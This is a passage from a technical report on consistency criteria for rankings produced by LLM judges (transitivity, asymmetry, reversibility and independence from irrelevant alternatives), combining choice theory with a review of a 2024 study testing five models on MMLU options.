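# Consistency criteria for preference rankings produced by AI judges: transitivity, asymmetry, reversibility and independence from irrelevant alternatives

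## Preference relations and how a judge is asked for them

Consistency criteria are conditions that a set of comparisons must meet to be read as a single ranking. Suppose a language model compares three answers to one question, two at a time, and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking fits these verdicts, because whichever answer is ranked first, the model preferred another to it. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) uses this pattern to explain a weakness of leaderboards that compare every system with one fixed opponent. If B is the opponent, A wins and C loses, so A ranks above C, even though the model preferred C when it compared the two directly.

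The example breaks transitivity, one of four conditions that researchers test such models for. The others are asymmetry (if the model prefers A to B, it does not also prefer B to A), reversibility (the ranking from worst to best is the reverse of the ranking from best to worst) and independence from irrelevant alternatives (adding or removing other options does not change the order of A and B).

This report calls the system under test the judge, the things it compares options, and its answer to one question a verdict. Developers use judges to evaluate models, supply rewards and preference data for training, and pick the best of several candidate answers (Feng, Wang and colleagues, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, 2025). Language models also reorder search results and recommendations. Zhao, Wang and Peng give these two uses as reasons to care whether the order is stable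 (*Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, 2024).

Saying that a judge "prefers" A to B means only that its output names A. This is close to the economist Paul Samuelson's 1938 proposal to define preference by choice, without reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), most economists did not go that far. The definition is enough for testing a judge, because the tests concern only whether its verdicts are consistent with one another.

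### Kinds of order

A preference relation is the set of ordered pairs (a, b) for which the judge prefers a to b, written a ≻ b. In the opening case, the relation consists of (A, B), (B, C) and (C, A). The definition allows incoherent relations. Three options give six ordered pairs of different options, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible relations, and most of them are not rankings of any kind.

A strict partial order is a relation in which no option stands above itself, no two options stand above each other, and A ≻ C whenever A ≻ B and B ≻ C. It can leave some pairs unranked. For example, a relation on A, B and C that contains only A ≻ B is a strict partial order. Of the 64 relations on three options in which no option stands above itself, 19 are strict partial orders.

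A weak order is a ranking that allows ties, such as A in first place with B and C sharing second. Ties must also carry over, so if A ties with B and B ties with C, then A ties with C. The partial order in the last paragraph breaks this rule if we read its gaps as ties, because C would tie with both A and B while A beats B. People easily produce such patterns. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so each ties with the next, yet the first and last taste quite different. Thirteen of the 64 relations are weak orders.

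A strict total order ranks every pair of options and has no ties. The order A ≻ B ≻ C, for example, contains the pair (A, C) as well as (A, B) and (B, C). Three options have six strict total orders, one for each way of arranging the options in a line.

The result depends on which kind of order a researcher takes as the standard. Zhao and colleagues define a ranking as a strict partial order and run all their experiments without ties. Feng and colleagues code each verdict as 1, 0 or −1, with 0 for equal quality, and count how many verdicts they would have to change to reach the nearest weak order. A judge that calls B and C equally good, and A better than both, is coherent by Feng and colleagues' standard, but it could not give that answer under a protocol without ties.

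All of these structures hold ordinal information, which records which option is better but not by how much. Cardinal information also includes the size of the differences. The scores 9, 8 and 2 produce the same order as the scores 9, 3 and 2, but the middle option is close to the best in the first case and close to the worst in the second. Economists once assumed they could work with amounts of pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that nobody had an accurate way to measure those amounts and that social scientists should use only ordinal comparisons.

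A language model can be prompted for either a ranking or numerical scores. Zhao and colleagues asked five models to rank the choices in multiple-choice exam questions and, separately, to give each choice a numerical score. The two prompts put the correct choice first about equally often (83.7% and 82.7% of the time for GPT-4o, 72.1% and 73.9% for Llama-3-70B). The scores do not necessarily carry cardinal information, because a judge can give a 9 and an 8 without the gap between them reflecting any stable quantity. The consistency criteria need only the order.

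### Three ways of asking

Judges answer in three main formats, which *JudgeStealer* (2026) defines in much the same way as earlier work. In pointwise elicitation, the judge scores a single option. In pairwise elicitation, it picks the better of two, sometimes with a tie allowed. In listwise elicitation, it ranks the whole set from best to worst. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple example of a pairwise prompt, in which the model acts as an expert evaluator, reads the question and two labelled responses, and decides which is better on helpfulness, accuracy and depth.

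The formats differ greatly in how many questions the judge must answer. The table gives the count for n options, for 6 (the number of answers Feng and colleagues compare for each question) and for 20 (the number of models Xu and colleagues rank).

| Format | Questions for n options | n = 6 | n = 20 | Can the answers form a cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, one score each | n | 6 | 20 | No |
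| Pairwise, one display order | n(n−1)/2 | 15 | 190 | Yes |
| Pairwise, both display orders | n(n−1) | 30 | 380 | Yes |
| Listwise, one full ranking | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

Researchers double the number of pairwise comparisons because many judges have a position bias, a tendency to favour an option for its place in the prompt. Pairwise comparison can be expensive. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used judges to estimate how capable models are from records of tasks the models had already solved. Scoring the records one at a time cost $2–7 for each half-year's group of models, while comparing them in pairs cost $55–105. The pairwise verdicts were more accurate, with a mean squared prediction error of 0.26, against 1.01 for the single scores.

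The last column of the table matters most for testing consistency. A judge that gives each option one score cannot produce a cycle, because any set of numbers has an order. The same holds for a list in which every option has one place. A list can have other defects, such as a repeated option, but Zhao and colleagues found in a pilot test that careful instructions kept these below 1%. A judge whose pairwise answers form a cycle will therefore still return a list without one when it sees all three options together. The absence of cycles in pointwise or listwise answers results from the format and is not evidence that the judge is consistent. Finding inconsistency in these formats requires asking more than once, with the options reordered, some of them removed, or the question reversed.

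Pairwise questions also fail to reveal some inconsistencies. If the judge sees each pair in only one order, asymmetry holds automatically, because there is no second verdict to contradict the first.

The answer scale also limits what a tester can observe. Forced choice, in which the judge has to name one option, rules out ties. When three options are compared in pairs, there are 2³ = 8 possible sets of forced verdicts, of which six match a strict total order and two are cycles. A judge that found all three options equally good and picked at random each time would produce a cycle in a quarter of cases. When ties are allowed, verdicts can still be inconsistent, because only 13 of the 27 possible sets are weak orders.

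Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared pairwise scales with two, three and five points and found that the two-point scale, which does not allow ties, agreed best overall with human labels. Their test somewhat favours that scale, because every pair has a labelled winner and their accuracy measure gives a tie half a point. In pointwise scoring, they found that coarse scales often cause ties, so a tie does not always mean that the judge has no preference. When they took the most likely score on a nine-point scale, GPT-4o tied 17% of the answer pairs in RewardBench, a collection of pairs with labelled winners, and Llama-3.1-8B tied 35%. On those tied pairs, the average of all possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, was higher for the labelled winner about 70% of the time.

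### Chance and choice probabilities

The same judge can answer the same question differently on two occasions, although this section has so far treated its verdict on a pair as fixed. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a raw score for every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities, and usually draws the token at random according to those probabilities. Before the conversion, it divides the raw scores by a setting called temperature. If the choice is between the tokens "A" and "B", and the raw score of "A" is higher by 1, the model writes "A" 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. This share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches 0.

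Much of the variation in judges' answers comes from the temperature setting. Earlier studies summarised in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, used a temperature of 0.7 in its main runs and attributed between 38% and 100% of the variance among repeated scores to it, depending on the judge.

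Even at temperature 0, a judge can give different verdicts on identical requests. Providers process requests in batches whose size varies with server load, and the batch size slightly changes the arithmetic. Willison (2025) reports an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab that identifies this as the main reason identical requests get different answers. A tiny numerical difference can change the verdict when two tokens are almost equally likely.

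An AI judge can be described by a choice probability p(a,b), the probability that it picks a over b when asked. This gives a preference relation if we write a ≻ b whenever p(a,b) is above 1/2, though this treats 0.51 and 0.99 alike. When the judge must choose and ties are not allowed, p(b,a) = 1 − p(a,b), provided that the probability refers to the pair and not to one display order. Researchers therefore often ask in both orders and average the results.

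One way to estimate a choice probability is to repeat the question and count the verdicts. If a judge picks A in 41 of 50 runs, the estimate is 0.82, with a margin of error of about 0.11 either way. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, did this for 29 pairs of answers with two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority. Around a third of the pairs got the same verdict all 50 times, while for 8 of the 29, more than a fifth of the verdicts went against the majority. Yagubyan had chosen answers of similar quality, so the figures describe hard cases. The display order also varied at random between runs, so some of the reversals may come from the order and not from chance.

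The same experiment shows that a pairwise verdict can suggest a stronger preference than the judge's scores support. When the two models scored each answer separately, the average gap was 0.19 points for one and 0.36 for the other on a ten-point scale, and neither model scored one set of answers significantly higher overall. In pairwise mode, they still named winners, even though they could declare a tie.

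Yagubyan needed 11 runs, on average, before the majority verdict matched the 50-run majority with 95% probability. Xu and colleagues avoid this repetition by reading the probability directly from the model. They give each answer its own identifying token, take the probabilities the model assigns to the two tokens at the point where it states its verdict, and rescale them to add up to 1. One query then yields a number such as 0.82 rather than just the verdict "A".

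This works only if the provider reveals the probabilities, and it works less well if the judge first writes out its reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning makes the final probabilities more extreme. For GPT-4o's pairwise verdicts on RewardBench, the average standard deviation fell from 0.065 to 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The written reasoning largely determines the verdict, so the probability is conditional on that one line of reasoning, and another run might reach the opposite answer. For judges that reason at length, repeating the comparison remains the more faithful method.

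### The Bradley–Terry model

Once there are choice probabilities for many pairs, researchers usually want a single score for each option. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a score s and sets

p(a,b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_a − s_b)).

Equal scores give a probability of 1/2, and the probability approaches 1 as the gap s_a − s_b grows. The probability depends only on this gap, so adding the same amount to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Inverting the formula gives the gap as the natural logarithm of the odds, p(a,b) / (1 − p(a,b)).

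Suppose a judge picks A over B 75% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. The odds are 3 to 1 and 4 to 1, so the score gaps are ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The gap between A and C has to be their sum, about 2.48, which gives odds of 12 to 1. Under the model, the judge should pick A over C 92% of the time. If the judge does so only 60% of the time, no set of scores fits all three probabilities, even though A still comes first and there is no cycle.

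Xu and colleagues fit this model to comparisons among all 20 of their systems to get a ranking that does not depend on one opponent. The fit always returns scores that can be put in order, even when the judge's preferences cannot. If a judge picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time, the best-fitting scores are all equal. The model then describes the judge as indifferent among all three, even though the judge has a clear preference on every pair.

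## What each criterion requires and how the four are related

Because a Bradley–Terry fit hides cycles, testers look for inconsistency in the verdicts themselves. Those verdicts depend on the set of options, the order in which the prompt shows them, and whether it asks for the best or the worst first. The economists Salant and Rubinstein (2008) model such choices in *(A, f)* by pairing a set A with a frame f, which is information that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. A default option is one of their examples of a frame.

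A judge's frame has two parts, the display order and the instruction. The judge is a function that takes a displayed list L and an instruction ("best first" or "worst first") and returns a ranking of the listed options. Let R(L, best) be the set of pairs (a, b) such that a comes before b in the best-first answer, and define R(L, worst) the same way for the worst-first answer. If a judge sees [A, B, C] and answers "B, A, C" when asked for the best first, R([A, B, C], best) contains (B, A), (B, C) and (A, C). The definitions below assume that the judge always gives the same answer to the same question. If its answers vary, transitivity needs a probabilistic version.

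| Criterion | Condition | What the tester changes |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If the best-first verdicts on pairs include (a, b) and (b, c), they include (a, c) | The pair |
| Asymmetry, as the swap test | R([a, b], best) = R([b, a], best) | The display order |
| IIA | If M is L with some options removed, R(M, best) is the part of R(L, best) that concerns the options in M | The set of options |
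| Reversibility | R(L, worst) contains (a, b) exactly when R(L, best) contains (b, a) | The instruction |

Transitivity and asymmetry are properties of a single preference relation. If the judge sees each pair in only one display order, asymmetry holds automatically. Regenwetter (2010) makes a similar point about forced-choice experiments in psychology, where asymmetry holds because respondents are not allowed to express indifference. Testers check asymmetry by pooling the verdicts from both display orders. The pooled relation contains both (A, B) and (B, A) exactly when the judge fails the swap test on that pair.

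IIA and reversibility each compare a judge's answers to different questions. Under IIA, the ranking of a smaller set is the restriction of the larger ranking, which is what remains after crossing out the removed options. Under reversibility, the worst-first ranking is the converse of the best-first ranking, with every pair reversed. Zhao and colleagues describe reversibility as asymmetry generalised from pairs to full rankings. But a judge that ranks by fixed scores and ignores the instruction to rank worst first will pass the swap test for asymmetry and fail reversibility on every pair.

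### A judge that copies the display order

A judge could ignore the options and the instruction and always return the list in the order shown. Given [A, B, C], it would answer "A, B, C".

A judge that always prefers the option shown earlier passes the transitivity test if the tester keeps the options in a fixed order. When the order is A, B, C, the judge prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. The same holds for any number of options, because display order is a strict total order. The judge also passes IIA if the remaining options keep their order when one is removed. Without B, the display is [A, C], and the judge still ranks A above C. If the tester randomly shuffles the two remaining options, C appears first half the time, and the judge then ranks C above A. An IIA test that shuffles the options therefore also measures position bias.

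The judge fails the other two tests. It prefers A when shown [A, B] and B when shown [B, A], so it fails the swap test on every pair. When told to rank "worst first", it should answer "C, B, A" but again answers "A, B, C", which makes A the worst option.

Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, prove a theorem that explains why copying the display order passes IIA. It concerns a chooser that picks one option from each displayed list. Their version of IIA requires that deleting an unpicked option leave the pick unchanged. A chooser satisfies this condition exactly when it follows a weak order and, within each group of tied options, always takes the first or always takes the last. The display-order judge is the extreme case, in which all options tie and the first one wins.

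Position can therefore affect the choices of a chooser that satisfies list IIA, but only among tied options. A milder position bias can break the condition. Suppose a judge gives A, B and C hidden scores of 9, 8 and 7, and adds 1.5 to whichever option it sees first. The tester compares the pairs in the display order C, B, A:

- C against B: 8.5 to 8, so C wins.
- B against A: 9.5 to 9, so B wins.
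- C against A: 8.5 to 9, so A wins.

These verdicts form a cycle. They also mean that no pick from [C, B, A] can satisfy list IIA. If the judge picks A, for example, deleting C leaves [B, A], from which it picks B. In the display order A, B, C, the same judge produces no cycle, because the bonus goes to the option that would have won anyway. So a judge with partial position bias can fail a transitivity test that a judge with total position bias passes, even though the partially biased judge's verdicts contain more information about quality.

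### Which criteria imply which

Asymmetry follows from transitivity together with irreflexivity, the rule that no option ranks above itself. If a relation contains both (a, b) and (b, a), transitivity requires it to contain (a, a) as well, which irreflexivity forbids. So if a tester pools the verdicts from both display orders, each failed swap also counts as a failure of transitivity. To separate cycles from position bias, the tester has to compute transitivity within one display order at a time.

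IIA implies transitivity if it holds for pairs as well as larger sets. Suppose the judge prefers a to b and b to c when it sees each pair alone. By IIA, its ranking of all three must put a above b and b above c, and therefore a above c. IIA then requires the judge to prefer a to c when it sees only those two. A cycle in the pairwise verdicts therefore shows that IIA fails, even if the tester never asks for a full ranking, because any ranking of the three options would contradict at least one of those verdicts.

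A judge can be transitive without satisfying independence from irrelevant alternatives. It may prefer A to B, B to C and A to C in pairs, which is transitive, and then rank all three as "C, B, A". Transitivity constrains only the pairwise verdicts, so it does not require the full ranking to agree with them.

If a judge satisfies IIA and passes the swap test, all its best-first answers follow one strict total order, however the options are displayed. By IIA, the judge ranks a and b in any list as it does when shown only that pair in the same display order. By the swap test, its verdict on the pair does not depend on which option comes first. These pairwise verdicts are also transitive, as just proved, so they form a strict total order. Rubinstein and Salant state a similar result for single picks, that a chooser satisfying list IIA follows one strict ranking exactly when reordering the list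 never changes its pick. If reversibility also holds, the worst-first answers follow the same order in reverse.

A few artificial judges show that each of these three conditions is necessary. Every test in the table keeps the remaining options in the same positions.

| Judge | Transitivity | Swap test | IIA | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the display order under both instructions | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
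| Copies the display order, and reverses it for "worst first" | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Ranks by fixed scores but ignores the instruction | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Ranks pairs alphabetically and longer lists in reverse, and follows the instruction | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Gives cyclic verdicts on pairs but ranks longer lists alphabetically, and follows the instruction | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
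| Ranks by fixed scores and follows the instruction | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

No single criterion is sufficient, because each is passed by at least three of the five incoherent judges in the table. The swap test, IIA and reversibility can each fail while the other three criteria hold. Transitivity cannot fail alone when the tester also asks for full rankings, because a judge that violates it also violates IIA. It is still useful on its own because many judges only compare pairs, and for them it is the only one of the four criteria that tests whether judgments of different pairs are consistent with each other.

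### Single choices, ties and Sen's conditions

A developer who uses a judge to pick the best of several answers sees only the top-ranked answer. The version of IIA for such choices is the economist Amartya Sen's property α, or contraction consistency. If the judge picks an option from a set, it must pick the same option from every subset that contains it. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, call this condition IIA, a name also used for different conditions in voting theory and in Luce's model of choice probabilities.

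Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, prove that picks from all subsets of a finite set satisfy α exactly when they come from one strict total order. Picks that come from such an order satisfy α because the best option in a large set is still the best in any smaller set that contains it. For the converse, let a₁ be the judge's pick from the whole set, a₂ its pick once a₁ is removed, a₃ its pick once a₂ is also removed, and so on. This sequence gives the order. For any subset S, let aₖ be the member of S that comes first in the sequence. Every other member of S was still available when the judge picked aₖ, so by α it must also pick aₖ from S alone.

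With three options there are 24 possible patterns of picks, because the judge can pick any of the three from the full set and either option from each of the three pairs. Only six patterns satisfy α, one for each strict total order, so a judge that picked at random would satisfy it a quarter of the time.

Property α does not guarantee that full rankings satisfy IIA, because it concerns only which option comes first. A judge may rank three options "A, C, B" but prefer B to C when it sees only those two. Its top choices are consistent with the order A, B, C, but its ranking of B and C depends on whether A is present.

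A tester also cannot check α with pairs alone. In *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, Dean (2015) describes a chooser whose picks from the three pairs of three options form a cycle. These picks satisfy α trivially, because no pair is a subset of another. The theorem requires data on at least every set of two or three options. That means 35 questions for 6 options and 1,330 for 20 options, which have more than a million possible subsets.

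If the judge may name several options as equally good, α is too weak, and Sen's property β is also needed. β requires that if two options are both among the best in a small set, and one of them is among the best in a larger set containing it, then so is the other. Suppose a judge ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C. Asked for every option that no other beats, it names A and B from the full set, and B and C from the pair B and C. These choices satisfy α, because A and B remain unbeaten in every smaller set. They violate β, because B and C tie as best in their pair, and B is among the best of the three but C is not. As Dean notes, α and β together hold exactly when the choices come from a complete and transitive relation, that is, a weak order.

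People sometimes violate α for good reasons. Osborne and Rubinstein retell a 1957 story by Luce and Raiffa about a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant. Offered salmon at $2.50 or steak at $4.00, the diner picks salmon. The waiter then says that fried snails and frog's legs are also available. The diner detests both but switches to steak, reasoning that a kitchen that offers such dishes probably cooks steak well. A new answer can inform a judge in the same way, for instance by pointing out an error in the answer the judge had ranked first.

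The usual reply is that the extra dishes changed the option. A steak from a good kitchen and a steak from an unknown kitchen are different options, and the diner is consistent if the ranking treats them separately. But a defender of α could explain away any violation this way, by splitting an option in two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* raises the related doubt that it may be impossible to tell which changes of menu are informative without relying on criteria like α. Testers can reduce the problem by adding options that carry no information about the others.

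### Why transitivity matters

Developers convert verdicts into numbers when they build leaderboards or supply rewards for training. A utility function gives each option a number so that a is at least as good as b exactly when a's number is at least as high. According to the representation theorem for finite sets, such a function exists if and only if the relation "at least as good as" is transitive and complete, meaning that it compares every pair.

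Any relation that comes from numbers is complete and transitive, because any two numbers can be compared and "at least as high" is transitive. To show that every complete and transitive relation can be represented by numbers, Osborne and Rubinstein number the options from worst to best. They give 1 to every option that is no better than any other, remove those options, give 2 to the worst of the rest, and continue until none remain. If A is best, B and C tie, and D is worst, then D gets 1, B and C get 2, and A gets 3. Transitivity guarantees that there is a worst option at each stage. In a three-way cycle, every option beats another, so no option can be given 1.

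Another argument for transitivity is the indecisiveness argument, described by Rubinstein and Segal (2012). Someone with cyclic preferences over A, B and C will prefer another available option whichever one they choose. This argument supports ruling out cycles of strict preference, which is a weaker condition than transitivity. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) explains that a relation without such cycles can guide choice from every finite set. For example, a judge that prefers A to B and B to C but ties A with C violates transitivity, yet it can still choose A because it prefers neither B nor C to A.

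The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that transitivity is part of what preferring means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared it to length, where it would be unclear what a number measured if "longer than" were not transitive. This argument fits leaderboards well, because readers assume that a system's position above another measures something.

### The money pump

The most famous argument for transitivity is that cyclic preferences can be exploited for money. *Money-Pump Arguments* illustrates this with an academic who has three possible contracts: A, a full professorship at $5,000; B, an associate professorship at $5,500; and C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank is worth a small loss of pay, but prefers C to A, because the difference in pay is then large enough to outweigh rank. The academic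 starts with A and pays the dean $20 to exchange it for C, another $20 to exchange C for B, and another $20 to exchange B for A. The academic then has the original contract again but is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the trades.

Someone who knows the dean's plan can avoid completing the circle by reasoning backwards. At the last exchange they would pay to swap B for A, so accepting B would leave them with A minus the payment. They prefer C to that, so they refuse to give up C.

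*Money-Pump Arguments* answers with a different sequence of offers, the Upfront Money Pump. The academic holds A and hears up to three offers, and accepting one ends the process. The first is to pay a small fee and keep A, the second is to take B, and the third is to take C. If they refuse all three, they keep A for free. At the third offer, the academic would take C, which they prefer to A. At the second, they would take B, because they prefer it to C and refusing would lead to C. Refusing the first offer would therefore lead to B. They prefer A to B even after a small enough fee, so foresight leads them to pay for something they already had. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, also address the objection that looking ahead protects people with cyclic preferences.

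Other critics suggest that the academic could decide in advance to refuse every offer and stick to that plan, or could treat "A, after paying when it was free" as a worse outcome than plain A. *Money-Pump Arguments* rejects both defences. It argues against the second that no sequence of choices would count as irrational if people could divide outcomes as finely as they liked. Two outcomes should count as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other.

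According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument also assumes that the options can be combined with payments, and that there is always some amount, however small, that the person would pay for a preferred exchange. Neither assumption directly describes a language model that compares answers, because the model owns nothing and makes no payments.

A developer who relies on a judge with cyclic preferences can lose money. Suppose a program keeps one draft and replaces it whenever the judge prefers a new one. The program can replace A with C, C with B, and B with A, and the developer pays for every comparison without getting a better draft. A judge that sees each pair in a separate prompt has no record of earlier exchanges, so it cannot look ahead or stick to a plan. Osborne and Rubinstein show that someone can exploit violations of α in a similar way, by alternating between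 a large set and a smaller one. They add that this works only if the victim does not notice.

Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that even if the classic money pump argument succeeds, it applies only to cycles of strict preference, while transitivity also rules out patterns that involve ties. Mongin considers Gustafsson's 2010 extension the most interesting attempt to cover those patterns. It replaces the options with lotteries and assumes that a rational person follows a dominance principle when choosing among them.

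### Several attributes, missing preferences and imperfect discrimination

Judge prompts often name several criteria, and combining them in a reasonable way can produce a cycle. Suppose a judge ranks three answers as A, B, C for helpfulness, as B, C, A for accuracy and as C, A, B for depth. If it prefers whichever answer in a pair ranks higher on at least two criteria, it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. These majority verdicts are intransitive even though the ranking on each criterion is transitive. This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory, with one judge's criteria in place of voters.

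The cycle comes from the majority rule, and other ways of combining criteria avoid it. A judge that adds up scores with fixed weights always produces a weak order. So does a judge that decides on accuracy first and uses helpfulness only to break exact ties. If the tie-breaker also applies to near ties, cycles can return. Suppose answers A, B and C score 9, 8 and 7 for accuracy, and C is the clearest and A the least clear. A judge that picks the clearer answer when accuracy scores differ by less than 1.5, and the more accurate answer otherwise, prefers C to B and B to A, but A to C.

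People often give intransitive answers when options have several attributes. Osborne and Rubinstein report an online questionnaire with 36 comparisons among nine holiday packages, which differed in city, hotel, food and price. By April 2018 about 1,300 people had answered, and only 15% of them gave fully transitive answers. The median respondent violated transitivity on 6 of the 84 possible triples. A quarter of respondents were inconsistent on a triple in which two packages were identical except for the order in which their features were listed. Osborne and Rubinstein also observe that such inconsistencies tend to embarrass people and lead them to change their answers, which suggests that people accept transitivity as a standard even when they violate it.

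A judge's preferences can be transitive but incomplete. For example, a judge that prefers one answer to another only if it is better in every respect will have no preference between a short, clear answer and a long, thorough one. More information sometimes fills such a gap, but some options may be too different to compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing between the destruction of the pyramids and the extinction of the giant panda.

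When a judge's preferences are incomplete, a utility function can still give better options higher numbers, but a higher number no longer proves a preference. Forcing the judge to choose hides the incompleteness. Suppose a judge prefers A to B and cannot compare C with either. It would look coherent if it always followed one order that fits this preference, such as A, B, C. If it instead guesses separately on each pair involving C, it will choose B over C and C over A a quarter of the time, which completes a cycle. A tester can find out that the cycle comes from two guesses by allowing the judge to decline a comparison.

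Ties cause similar trouble when they hide small differences. Jamison and Lau (1973), in *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice*, note that weak orders assume a virtually perfect ability to tell options apart. The coffee cups with one more grain of sugar each show how this fails. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, proposed a more forgiving structure, the semiorder, which allows for differences too small to notice. In its simplest form, each option has a utility u, and

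a ≻ b exactly when u(a) − u(b) > δ,

where the threshold δ is the smallest difference that the judge can exceed before it states a preference. Utilities of 9, 8 and 7 with a threshold of 1.5 make A tie with B and B tie with C, while A beats C.

The judge with the first-place bonus produces this pattern if the tester shows each pair in both orders and records a tie whenever the verdict changes. Its verdicts on A and B and on B and C change with the order, so both are recorded as ties, and only its preference for A over C remains. This removes the cycle that appeared in one display order and leaves a semiorder whose threshold is the size of the bonus.

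Strict preference remains transitive in a semiorder. If a exceeds b by more than δ, and b exceeds c by more than δ, then a exceeds c by more than 2δ. In a semiorder, it is also true that if a ≻ b and b ≻ c, any fourth option d must be worse than a or better than c, because a and c are too far apart for d to be indistinguishable from both. The natural reply to the objection from imperfect discrimination is therefore to require transitivity for strict preferences but not for ties.

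This choice changes how many answers count as inconsistent. When ties are allowed, 14 sets of verdicts on three options are not weak orders. Of these, 6 have the coffee-cup pattern, with two ties and one preference, and are acceptable as semiorders. In 6 more, the judge prefers A to B and B to C but ties A with C, or does the same with the options renamed. These violate transitivity of strict preference without forming a cycle, so the classic money pump argument applies only to the remaining 2, which are strict cycles. Measuring the distance to the nearest weak order, as Feng and colleagues do, counts a coffee-cup pattern as one wrong verdict, although a judge with perfectly stable scores and a limited ability to tell them apart would give the same answers.

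## The 2024 study that tested all four criteria together

In August 2024, Zhao and colleagues presented a short paper at a workshop in Bangkok that tested the same five language models on all four criteria. Researchers had already measured some of them. Earlier that year, *LLM-RankFusion* (2024) had models compare search passages in both display orders and counted the inconsistent triads. Zhao and colleagues added reversibility and independence from irrelevant alternatives, and defined all four criteria in terms of order theory.

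The study tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama-3-70B, Qwen1.5-72B and Qwen1.5-110B. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the scores are dated, but the measures are still worth examining because anyone who tests a new model has to make the same choices about ties, removed options and display order.

The abstract concludes that the models show "a strong positional bias and poor transitivity", and that irrelevant alternatives easily sway their preferences. The results support the conclusion about positional bias better than the other two. The abstract does not mention that positional bias can raise the transitivity score, that indifference can look like inconsistency, or that the correct answer is an odd choice of irrelevant alternative.

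### How the tests worked

The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Zhao and colleagues used 1,140 of them, an average of 20 per subject, each with one correct answer and three wrong ones. They set the temperature to zero and did not allow ties.

To test asymmetry and transitivity, each model compared every pair of options in both display orders, which took 12 comparisons per question, or 13,680 per model. The verdicts fill a matrix like the invented one below, where the row gives the option shown first, the column gives the option shown second, and 1 means that the model picked the first. The model in this example picks the correct answer, A, whenever it is in the pair, and otherwise picks the option shown first.

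| Shown first | A second | B second | C second | D second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | – | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | – |

The asymmetry score is the percentage of pairs for which both display orders produce the same winner. In the matrix, the two entries for such a pair differ, as they do for A and B. The example passes on the three pairs that include A and fails on the other three, so it scores 50. The five models tested scored between 67.1 and 82.8, compared with 49.9 for random answers. GPT-4o scored lowest, with a verdict that changed with the display order on about one pair in three.

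Zhao and colleagues computed transitivity separately for the entries above the diagonal, which all come from one display order, and the entries below it, which come from the reverse. Each triangle holds six verdicts, one per pair. They scored each triangle by comparing its verdicts with their transitive closure, the smallest transitive relation that contains them. To build the closure, one adds a ≻ c wherever the relation contains a ≻ b and b ≻ c, until there is nothing left to add. A strict total order is its own closure, while the closure of a cycle includes pairs that contradict the original verdicts. The models scored between 89.1 and 96.9, with GPT-4o again the lowest, compared with 59.4 for random answers.

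To test independence from irrelevant alternatives, Zhao and colleagues had the model rank all four options, removed one, and had it rank the other three. They compared the new ranking with the old one, minus the removed option, using a similarity score based on edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into another. Similarity was between 49.7 and 65.9 when they removed the correct answer, and between roughly 65 and 81 when they removed another option.

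These similarity scores make the rankings look more consistent than they were. Under the most common definition, Levenshtein distance, an edit inserts, deletes or substitutes one item, and any two different orders of three options are exactly two edits apart. If the score is 1 minus a third of the distance, as a percentage, every changed ranking scores 33.3, however large the change, and random rankings average 44.4. On that scale, a score of 49.7 means the ranking stayed the same only about a quarter of the time, and 65.9 means about half the time.

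In the reversibility test, each model ranked the options once in descending order and once in ascending order. The second ranking was the exact reverse of the first for 28.3% to 44.6% of questions, depending on the model. Four options can appear in 24 orders, so random rankings would be exact reverses about 4% of the time. With 1,140 questions, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, much smaller than the gap between the best and worst models.

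GPT-4o did best on reversal, despite having the worst asymmetry score. Both results are possible because a model can follow the instruction to rank worst first and still choose by position when a comparison is close. The study therefore gives no single ranking of the five models by consistency.

### Forced rankings of wrong answers

An exam question has a correct answer but usually no correct order for the wrong ones. If the question asks for the capital of France, Rome is no better an answer than Madrid. A judge that ranks Paris first and ties the other cities is coherent, but Zhao and colleagues required the judge to pick a winner from every pair and rank every option.

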